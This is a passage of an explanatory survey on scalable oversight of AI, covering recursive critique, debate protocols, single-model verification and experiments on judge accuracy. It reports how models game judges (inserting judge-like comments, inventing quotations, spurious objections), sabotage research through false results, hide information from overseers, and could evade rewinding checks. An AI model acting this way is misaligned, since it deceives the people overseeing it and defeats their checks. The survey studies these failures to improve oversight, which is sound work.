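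Planting flaws works less well for fiction. If an editor moves a character's scar from one cheek to the other, a good critic should notice. Removing the second cup of tea from the lighthouse opening would also make the opening worse, but it would leave no mistake for a critic to quote.

### Critics of critics

If people can't judge a critique, a model could criticise it, and so on. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested this with people criticising people, people criticising models and models criticising models. It concludes that criticising a critique is easier than writing the original critique, and that the same holds at higher levels.

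Saunders and colleagues' results are less encouraging. Their judges agreed on which of two critiques was more helpful about 75 per cent of the time, no more often than they agreed on which of two summaries was better. Agreement doesn't measure accuracy, but this result suggests that critiques are not always easier to judge than the work they critique. Higher levels of critique may also become easier to judge because they cover less of the original task. For example, a person may be able to tell whether a critique quotes a story fairly without knowing whether the story is good.

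### Critics that help the writer

The newest critics for open-ended writing are trained to improve the next draft. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) first compared larger and smaller critics while keeping the model that revised the text the same. A model judge rated the larger critics' critiques as better, but on average they improved the text little more than the smaller critics' did. Larger writer models made better use of the same critiques. A useful critique therefore has to suit the writer model's ability as well as identify a real problem.

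To train such a critic, Kim and colleagues had it write four critiques of a draft, and a writer model revised the draft once for each. Both models were based on Qwen3-8B. A judge, gpt-oss-120B, read the prompt, draft, critique and revision. It gave a high score if the critique identified a real weakness, the writer followed the critique and that aspect of the draft improved. This keeps the critic from earning credit for an unrelated improvement. Kim and colleagues then trained the writer to prefer revisions that beat its first drafts.

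| Critic behind the revisions | Writer's score on WritingBench |
|---|---|
| None (writer before training) | 72.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B, without critic training | 75.4 |
| 8B critic, rewarded for critiques that look good | 75.2 |
| 8B critic, rewarded for better revisions | 75.6 |
| 8B critic, rewarded for the whole process | 76.0 |
| Same, with critic and writer trained in alternation | 76.7 |

Most of the gain came from having any reasonable critic, but the content of the critiques also mattered. Before the writer received any training, revising a draft with a critique of it raised its score by 2.8 points, compared with 1.0 for revising without a critique and 0.6 for revising with a critique of a different text.

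Three students also compared the trained writers' outputs on 50 prompts without knowing which writer produced which. By majority vote, they preferred the writer trained with the full reward to the original on 42 prompts, with five ties. They preferred the version trained in alternation to the single-stage version on 36 prompts and the single-stage version on five, with eight ties. This is better evidence than the benchmark alone, though the sample is small.

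Kim and colleagues train critics to help a writer rather than a judge. They reward critiques that lead to a revision the model judge rates highly, so a critic could learn to recommend whatever that judge overrates. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the same best candidate as the original judge for 89.5 per cent of a sample of prompts, which makes a bias peculiar to one model less likely, but both models could share a bias.

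### How errors build up

Suppose a judge splits a novel into 16 parts and needs a correct verdict on all of them. If each verdict is correct with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that all are correct is

0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.44

The judge would need to be right about each part 99.7 per cent of the time to have a 95 per cent chance of being right about all of them. A second check that caught half the errors would raise the chance of being right about all of them from 44 to 67 per cent.

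This calculation suits a search for a fatal flaw, where a single mistake can change the result. It is too pessimistic if the final score is an average, because random errors in the parts partly cancel out, as they do when many readers score one story. If the errors always occur together, the chance of getting every part right rises to 95 per cent, but averaging no longer reduces them.

Errors can also pass from one round of training to the next. Suppose each round adds wrong verdicts on 2 per cent of outputs. If half of the previous round's errors also carry over, the error rate stays below 4 per cent. If each earlier error instead causes 1.5 new ones, the rates in the first four rounds are 2, 5, 9.5 and about 16 per cent. Leike and colleagues leave open which pattern is more realistic. They suggest using several helpers and training models to look for earlier mistakes.

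Leike and colleagues think that if developers could keep the errors within bounds, they could argue that the whole chain is safe, much as mathematicians prove a statement by induction. Such a proof shows that a statement is true for the first number and that, whenever it is true for one number, it is true for the next. But if each step only nearly preserves a property, the property can disappear after many steps. The result from book summaries is discouraging, although it comes from a weak model that couldn't go back to the original text.

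### Is a story the sum of its parts?

Even perfect verdicts on the parts may not add up to a correct verdict on the whole. Suppose a writer has a comic and a solemn version of both the opening and the ending of a story, and readers score the four combinations:

| | Comic ending | Solemn ending |
|---|---|---|
| Comic opening | 80 | 40 |
| Solemn opening | 40 | 80 |

Scoring the openings and endings separately and adding the results cannot reproduce this table. The two matching stories use both openings and both endings between them, and so do the two mismatched ones, so the two pairs would have to have equal totals, but their totals in the table are 160 and 80.

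One remedy is to judge the relations between parts as well. Sixteen parts form 120 pairs and 560 groups of three, so nobody can check them all in detail. A helper could look for the important ones, for example by asking whether the ending uses something from the opening. But someone has to know which relations matter, and in an original story the important ones may be new.

*UniCreative* (2026) uses a critic model to write separate criteria for each prompt, such as a request for blessings for a friend's daughter's wedding. This makes the judge less likely to overlook something the task requires, but the result is still a list of criteria. *Writer-R1* describes open-ended writing as involving several interacting qualities, and separate scores can miss those interactions.

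But recursive reward modelling doesn't require anyone to add up scores. The person can read the story, consider the helpers' reports and reach an overall verdict. For a story of 1,000 words that takes five minutes, so the objection is weak. It is much stronger for a ten-volume series or a safety assessment based on thousands of experiments, because the judge may never see all of the material.

### Persuasive critiques that are wrong

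A critic could also tell the judge that the second cup of tea in the lighthouse opening serves no purpose. The text doesn't explain the cup, so a reader in a hurry might agree and mark the story down. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of good work may be indistinguishable from a sound critique of poor work. The risk grows if the critic is trained on people's approval, because it can then learn which false criticisms people believe.

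Evidence makes some false critiques easier to reject. McAleese and colleagues' critic quotes the code each comment refers to, and contractors who worked with it often deleted some of its comments. Planted bugs also give the people who rate critiques a specific error to look for. But a quotation won't help the judge catch the mistake about the cup, because the critic described the text correctly and misunderstood its effect.

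Researchers have studied these limits in a word-guessing game where the judge was a program with deliberate faults. One model gave clues meant to point to some words and away from others, and a second model criticised the clues. The critiques made up for the judge's failure to check some of the forbidden words. They did not help when the judge was biased about which words were similar, because it applied the same bias to the critiques. Since the faults were programmed in, these results follow from the design and are little evidence of how often people make each kind of mistake. The researchers also rewarded the clue-giver for fooling the judge, and it took a stronger incentive to produce cheating when the judge had help than when the judge worked alone.

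The judge could also hear a reply to each critique. A second model might explain what the cup implies about Ines. In debate, two models argue against each other in this way before a judge.

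## Debate between AI systems: the rules and the theory

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while at OpenAI. The judge in a debate only has to settle the points that the two models still dispute. Later theory is about when an honest model can count on winning.

### The game

1. Two models, usually called Alice and Bob, see the same question, and each gives an answer.
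2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
3. A judge reads the exchange and picks the model that gave the most useful true information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training adjusts both models.

Suppose the question is whether a long fantasy novel contradicts itself, and Alice says it doesn't. Bob replies that iron burns elves in chapter 3, but an elf wears an iron crown in chapter 20. Alice points to a sentence in chapter 12 that describes the crown as wood painted to look like iron. The judge has to check only that sentence. A judge who had heard only Bob's criticism would have decided wrongly.

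The models choose their own answers and are allowed to agree, so neither has to defend a false answer. After training, developers can skip the debate and use a model's first answer, because the model has learned to give answers that survive a challenge. People don't need to judge every training debate, since a reward model can learn to predict their verdicts.

Some of the rules would seem odd in a debating competition. A model can win by refuting one of its opponent's points and ignoring the rest, but it loses if it switches to a new line of argument. If an argument combines many pieces of weak evidence, the models must state how confident they are in each one, and a model can attack a weak piece only if its opponent overstated it. The judge should reward a model that admits it doesn't know the answer and shows why nobody could know it.

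The theory depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as a claim to test in each setting. If it holds, each model does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can.

### Why one disputed step can settle a long argument

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 16. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. To defend her answer, she has to give a count for each half of the range, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this with the disputed half until a single number is left.

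| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's counts for the halves | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge checks that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. The argument is a tree ending in 16 numbers, but the debate followed only one path through it. For a range of a million numbers, the debate would need only about 20 steps. Alice could have put her mistake elsewhere, but her counts have to add up, so a wrong total always leaves a wrong count in at least one half. If she had said six and counted honestly, Bob would have had nothing false to dispute.

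The method works here because the counts for the halves determine the count for the whole, which isn't true of the story whose comic opening needs a comic ending. The method also requires Bob to know which half is wrong.

### What optimal play could achieve

Irving and colleagues measure the power of debate by replacing the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. Alone, the program can solve the problems in P. If a model gives it a proof to check, it can handle the problems in NP. Each further turn adds a quantifier, as in the formula for recursive reward modelling:

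∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Here q is the question, the x's are the statements and H is the judge's verdict. The formula means that Alice can open with a statement that leaves her an answer to any reply from Bob, and so on until the judge decides in her favor. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, optimal play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Examples include perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns, and simulating a physical process for an enormous number of steps.

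The theorem assumes that both models have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies H without error. It doesn't show that training would produce perfect play. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical systems to solve all of PSPACE.

Human judges tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. They may also reject a premise that both models accept, and because a debate follows one path, Bob's refutation may rest on that premise. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, selecting better ones or training them, but they leave open whether people can judge well enough for debate to work.

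### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest model splits a false claim into parts so that one part must be false but neither model can tell which. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues report in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that such arguments also arose naturally in earlier experiments.

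Their example is a very large number, the product of two secret primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. Both models can run a quick test that shows she is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time. Alice divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of the large number into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false, but he can only guess which, and Alice then splits the range he picks into ten smaller ranges. Even if six rounds were enough to reach a claim the judge could check, Bob would guess right every time in only one debate in a million.

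The judge can't side with Bob whenever he insists that there is a flaw somewhere, because Bob could then defeat any correct argument that has hard parts. In this example the judge could run the quick test, but most questions have no independent check. A safety assessment might rest on hundreds of plausible claims about experiments, and a reviewer could be sure that the conclusion is wrong without being able to find the error.

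### Doubly-efficient debate

One solution is to require an argument in which a person could check every step. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice writes out all her work, Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and people judge only that step. Alice can't claim that a huge range of numbers contains no factor, because nobody could check this in one step. The judge can also question separate copies of each model that haven't seen the rest of the debate, so a model that tailors its story to each question risks contradicting itself.

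"Doubly efficient" means that both the judge and the honest model need only modest resources. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest model can win using about as much computation as the task itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The amount of human judgement needed does not grow with the length of the argument, so people could supervise the drafting of a long contract by judging a few of its sentences. In this version, developers keep running the debate after training and trust Alice's output only if Bob finds no fault with it.

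People may disagree about a step, so the protocol also allows human judgement to be a probability. In one example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods. She estimates that three-quarters of people would agree the flaw is clear. If Bob objects, raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

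Small errors in such estimates could add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore needs a condition on the whole procedure, which mathematicians call K-Lipschitz:

change in the probability of the final result < K × largest change in any one judgement's probability

If K is 2 and every share moves by at most one percentage point, the final probability moves by less than two points. The number of ratings grows with K². If K is as large as the number of steps, which can happen when everything depends on every step, the method no longer saves human effort.

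A constant amount of human judgement can still be a large amount. With K at 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, because it has to detect an error of a fraction of a percentage point. A practical version would have to be much less strict, since a hundred raters can estimate a share of 75 per cent only to within about nine percentage points. Under the theorem, a right answer then has at least a 60 per cent chance of winning and a wrong one at most 40 per cent, and repeating the debate widens the gap.

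The main drawback of the method is that it requires a full written argument. For a large computer program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. The method can't handle questions that have no argument of manageable length that people could check, and some questions may be like this.

### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol brings back the splitting of claims but no longer asks Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true:

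1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. Together these imply a new probability for the original claim.
4. Alice gains if the new probability differs from the old one in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
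5. She picks a subclaim, and they repeat the process. In the last round, a human verdict takes the place of Bob's new probability.

Alice's reward in each round is

reward = weight × direction × (new probability − old probability)

The direction is +1 if she called the estimate too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. There is also a small initial reward, which is larger on average when her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate.

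Suppose Alice correctly claims that a novel has no contradictions, and Bob gives this a probability of only 0.3. She calls the estimate too low and splits the claim into three, about the timeline, the characters and the magic. If Bob admits that all three are true, the new probability is 1 and she gains 0.7 times the weight. To stay consistent with 0.3, he has to underrate at least one subclaim, but he can spread the error of 0.7 across all three, at about 0.23 each. The protocol compensates by tripling the weight in the next round. Bob eventually has to correct himself or face the human verdict, and Alice's gain at that point outweighs her earlier losses.

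In the example about prime factors, Bob can dispute Alice's main claim without relying on luck. He gives each of the ten ranges a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor and says that exactly one range contains a factor, so his estimates imply that her main claim is false. Suppose Alice picks a range and says that 90 per cent is too low. If the truth about that range came out, she would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 once in ten, for an average of zero. She can expect to gain only if she knows more than Bob about which range contains the factor.

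Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice who knows the answer to every subclaim can earn a positive reward against any Bob, provided her way of splitting the claim is stable. They also prove that some Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average reward low with not much more computation than she uses, whether or not the split is stable. This second result depends on splitting each claim into very few parts, because the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of q × 2³ᑫ for q parts, which is about 1,500 for three parts and more than 10 billion for ten.

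A split of a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if the main answer changes with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those favourable studies, or a sixth of all studies, would have to change sides to cancel the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. An argument that fails if any of its 100 steps fails has a ρ of 100. Training needs on the order of ρⁿ debates to give a useful signal, where n is the number of rounds. For three rounds, that is 64 debates if ρ is 4 and a million if ρ is 100.

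The protocol rejects some true arguments because it can't distinguish a true argument with an unstable split from a false one. For example, the claim that a detective story's solution works has an unstable split if every clue has to fit, while the claim that most of its chapters are exciting may have a stable one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest giving mathematical steps to a proof checker such as Lean and using debate for claims that rest on a body of uncertain evidence.

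These guarantees hold on average, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular question. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Nobody can run the procedure it uses to construct him, because each step needs the right answers, and it is not known whether ordinary training would find him. Three of the authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

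### Checking a single model

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able models with the right incentives, and that one of the models must tell the truth. Irving and colleagues hoped training would produce this truthfulness rather than assuming it. But their guarantee fails if both models aim to deceive the judge rather than beat each other.

Theorists have known since the early 1990s that one untrusted model can prove the answer to any PSPACE problem to a much weaker checker. The proof method needs an exact definition of the whole calculation, which isn't available when some steps depend on a person's judgement. Debate still works in that case, which is partly why it became popular among theorists. No single-model method can work for every such calculation, because if the result depends on every human judgement, the checker has to check them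 all.

Chen and colleagues therefore require the calculation to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small share of the human answers change. Suppose a model assesses a novel by predicting how readers would answer 10,000 small questions, and the overall result could change only if more than 5 per cent of its predictions were wrong. If the result is wrong, a check of 60 randomly chosen predictions will include a wrong one about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), and 60 checks would also be enough for a million questions.

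The model must not be able to adjust its answers based on which ones people will check. Chen and colleagues make it send checksums, short summaries that tie it to its answers, before the checking begins. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) save the model's state and restore it before each new question, so no answer can depend on the other questions. This takes much less work from the checker, but it fails if the model can store notes outside the saved state. Many AI agents can use files and the web, so developers would have to block that access or undo any changes the agent made there.

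Guan and colleagues tested their method on calculations that called a small digit-recognition program up to 67 million times. The checker typically called the program only about 76 times. Checking was faster than redoing the calculation only when the calculation made more than about seven million calls, and for the largest calculation it took an eighth of the time. This shows that the method can be run, but the test replaced the human judge with a program that, unlike a person, gives the same answer every time.

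Chen and colleagues also have a method for calculations that aren't necessarily robust, which works if the source of answers is a low-degree polynomial. The values of such a function at some points determine all its other values. Developers can convert a database into this form, but there is no reason to think human judgement has it.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Their argument rests on four claims:

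1. Training has made the agent good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The agent won't become much less honest while in use, because its training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. For the first claim, developers need assurance that the agent tried good strategies during training and didn't hold back. The second depends on theory like that described above, and obfuscated arguments and systematic human errors could both undermine it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention another gap, that models could hide information in the subclaims they choose. The fourth claim is necessary because debate can ensure honesty only on average. An agent that is right 99 per cent of the time will make about 100 mistakes in 10,000 tasks, and the argument fails if any one of them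 could be catastrophic.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in established safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while alignment researchers have mostly used one to justify a system after building it. The debate sketch covers both training and use but concentrates on one hazard.

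### Yudkowsky and Irving on whether the problem is solvable

Irving, who has worked on most of these protocols, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. The LessWrong user gustaf (2026) published the text as *Transcript*. Yudkowsky opened by saying he expects superalignment, the alignment of systems far more capable than people, to be beyond current human institutions and any similar ones. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

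According to a summary of his June 2026 interview with Reed, a host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Irving thinks nobody has a strong argument that AI companies' present plans will work, so his disagreement doesn't come from confidence in those plans. He also expects a crucial change as models move beyond human intelligence. In response, he helped found Resolution, a non-profit that is pursuing several neglected lines of alignment research at once.

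The history of debate theory partly supports both Irving and Yudkowsky. Researchers identified a serious flaw in 2020 and had a partial repair within five years, which is the kind of progress Irving is counting on. But the repair excludes many arguments, and most of the gaps in the safety case remain. Yudkowsky's claim is also about institutions, so a better theorem wouldn't be enough to answer it unless developers also used the resulting method carefully.

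### When people can't give an exact verdict

The theorems model human judgement as an oracle. The protocol can query it for answers but has no access to the reasoning behind them, and whatever people answer counts as correct.

| Protocol | What people judge | What it assumes about their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (2018) | The end of one line of argument | The verdict there is correct |
| Doubly-efficient debate | One disputed step | Each step has a fixed answer, or a fixed share of people who would say yes |
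| Prover-estimator debate | The last subclaim | It has a fixed yes-or-no answer |
| Single model, robust calculation | A random sample of answers | A small share of changed answers wouldn't alter the result |
| Single model, low-degree oracle | One answer | Answers follow a simple mathematical pattern |

If readers disagree about whether a story's ending works, the question has no fixed yes-or-no answer. Developers could ask a panel and take the majority verdict, but this can introduce errors. If 55 per cent of all readers would say yes, the majority of a panel of 25 would still say no about three times in ten, and an honest model would then lose the debate by chance.

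Doubly-efficient debate avoids this by making the question what share of readers would say yes, which has a true answer even when readers disagree. But someone has to choose the readers. General readers and MFA-trained readers can have opposite preferences, so a model that correctly predicts the general readers' share would win with a panel of general readers and lose with a panel of MFA graduates. The theorem holds for both panels, so it doesn't help choose between them.

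Shared mistakes are a greater danger for the safety assessment, where the last step may have a true answer that people get wrong. Suppose 90 per cent of reviewers wrongly believe that an experiment would have exposed a hidden objective. To win, a model has to predict that 90 per cent will say so, and the debate confirms their mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when people are wrong about some questions.

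Robust calculations tolerate a few wrong answers, even when people share the mistake. Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement because human judgement is prone to error, and suggest rephrasing questions or taking the majority of several people's answers. These methods reduce random error, and rephrasing may expose a mistake that comes from the wording. But the people who check the sample also supply the answers that count as right. If they share a mistaken belief that affects more answers than the calculation can tolerate, a model that repeats the mistake will pass every check.

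## Debate in experiments and on questions of taste

Trials of debate usually compare it with two other conditions. In one, an unaided judge answers the question. In the other, called consultancy, one person or model argues for a single answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can usually ask questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a model argues as hard for wrong answers as for right ones.

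### Stories the judge cannot read

Michael and colleagues needed debaters who knew more than the judge, so they chose difficult questions about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words and let only the debaters read the stories. Each question came with one right and one wrong answer. The judge saw the arguments and short quotations that software had checked against the text. Twelve of the 19 participants came from New York University's debate team. Judges saw only 3.5 per cent of the story in an average debate but chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent in consultancy.

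When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, this advantage disappeared, partly because GPT-4 was poor at deceiving judges. As a consultant arguing for the wrong answer, it succeeded 13 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for people in the same role.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked the same kind of question using a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the debate used the most persuasive one.

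| Debaters | Judges | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the other side. The judge became less accurate, however, when consultants were more persuasive. These results support the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when software checks the quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without such checks, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

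Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small model by having it debate copies of itself. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points, while training consultants to persuade brought no such gain. They also tried showing the judge a separate case for each answer, with no chance for either side to reply. This closed most of the gap between consultancy and debate, so more of debate's advantage came from hearing both sides than from the rebuttals.

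### When the judge sees everything

Much of debate's advantage in these trials comes from hiding the story from the judge. A judge who hasn't read it can do little more than guess, so almost any relevant quotation helps, and each debater has a reason to supply the ones the other leaves out. The trials therefore measure how well debate brings facts to a judge who lacks them, and provide little evidence about whether it helps a judge who has all the facts but cannot work out what follows from them.

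In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks. When only the debaters could see the source text, debate helped all but the weakest of the judges, though letting the judges read the text helped more. On tasks such as mathematics and logic, where judges saw everything the debaters saw, GPT-3.5 judged better with a debate than alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse.

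Debate still beat consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant has to defend so many wrong answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that consultancy can encourage judges to rely too much on the apparent expert. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. In those cases, judges tended to believe a lone consultant whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

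That trade can be worthwhile in training even if the judge's overall accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model's answers are right 84 per cent of the time. With a lone consultant, the judge accepts 95 per cent of the right answers and rejects 20 per cent of the wrong ones. With an opponent, the judge accepts 89 per cent of the right answers and rejects 50 per cent of the wrong ones. The judge is right about 83 per cent of the time in both cases, but the share of wrong answers that earn a reward falls from 80 to 50 per cent.

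In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of newer models on programming problems and logic puzzles, with nothing hidden from the judge. The stronger model in each pair answered, and a critic could agree or disagree. For three of the pairs, the judge's verdicts were better with the critic than when the stronger model defended its answer alone. They improved by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

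In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often counted the critic's disagreement as evidence without checking it. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit with less work. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Developers also need correct answers to find out whether a critic is better than the judge, which makes this condition hard to apply where oversight matters most.

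### Judges with opinions of their own

The judges of the science-fiction questions had no reason to prefer either answer, but later work tested debate on people who already held views on the subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o argued each side with access to relevant sources. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent.

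Consultancy was especially harmful when the judge was initially right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer. About half of those judges changed their minds. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream views and 4.7 points among sceptics. The difference among sceptics could be due to chance, so there is less evidence that debate is better for judges who start out with mistaken views.

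The largest recent human trial is less convincing than its headline figures suggest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave 507 people questions about little-known science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after consultancy.

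But the debate group started below chance. If those people had tossed coins instead, their accuracy would have risen to about 50 per cent, which accounts for more than half of the improvement. Judging from the percentages, the two groups had about 92 and 80 people, and chance could easily produce the nine-point difference between their final scores in groups of that size.

Results for model judges varied. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. Claude's decline could be due to chance, but Gemma's is too large for that. These results matter more for most developers than the result for human judges, because training would require far more verdicts than people can give.

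### Debate as a training signal

None of these trials shows what happens when a policy trains for a long time on verdicts from debates. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on competition-style mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). One Gemini model learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model, which was not updated during training, voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was right. If six votes favoured the solver, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

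Without a critic, the policy soon over-optimised and learned to insert comments written to look like the judge's. When training was 30 per cent complete, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without one and 77.3 for a policy trained with an answer checker, so debate recovered 45 per cent of the gap. Accuracy with a critic also stayed near its peak, which is the more useful result. Developers who have no verifier can't tell when to stop training, so a method whose accuracy declines slowly is valuable even if its peak is only slightly higher.

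This result depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning, the critic learned to invent quotations and accuse the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy improved but the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

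A word limit may do more harm in debates about fiction. A critic can identify an arithmetic error in one line, but may need several pages to explain why a novel's ending fails. Kenton and colleagues also warn that a judge may find it much harder to distinguish plausible arguments from sound ones when there is no objective answer.

### Thin evidence on creative writing

There is much less evidence on using debate to judge creative writing, and the studies described here cover very short texts. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, collected ratings from five people on 200 Persian literary texts, many only a sentence long. Seven models then rated the same texts. On average, their scores correlated with people's at about 0.40 for originality and 0.07 for attractiveness. Having several models debate their ratings did not consistently improve the results, nor did giving them examples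 or taking a vote.

Debate added little, if anything, to a system for judging Chinese holiday greetings. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, had one model list a greeting's strengths and another its weaknesses, after which a third gave a verdict and a fourth reviewed it. The verdicts matched the labels of 87.6 per cent of 2,000 greetings, compared with 85.5 per cent for a single judge with carefully optimised instructions. The labels were based on how often people clicked on and copied each greeting, which depends on more than quality. Wei and colleagues also used each method to train models to write greetings, and human experts rated the two sets of greetings almost equally well.

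*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses debate to write creative texts and a single model to judge them. This judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81 per cent of pairs. Carro and colleagues also cite their earlier work on subjective questions, in which judges could favour whichever model spoke second. None of these results shows whether debate would help people judge a complete story.

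### A dispute about an ending

Debate could help evaluate a story's ending. Suppose the lighthouse story about Ines continues for a thousand words and ends with her leaving on the supply boat. Alice argues that earlier scenes prepare this ending, and Bob argues that they don't.

| Point in dispute | Bob | Alice | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anything before the last scene suggest that Ines might leave? | Nothing does | In the second scene, she asks the boatman "what he charged for one" | The quotation |
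| Is she asking about a passage? | She means a sack of coal | The boatman answers that the cabin is warm enough in April | The next line of the story |
| Do readers notice the hint? | Hardly anyone would | Attentive readers would | Asking people who have not read the last scene what they expect |
| Is a faint hint enough? | Readers should feel an ending coming | An ending can surprise at first and make sense on rereading | A standard of taste |

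Bob is wrong on the first two points, and a judge who had read only his critique might have marked the story down for a fault it doesn't have. The third point is a factual question about readers, so neither model can settle it by argument. Even if Alice and Bob agreed that 6 of 20 people who stopped before the last scene expected Ines to leave, they could still disagree about whether the ending is good.

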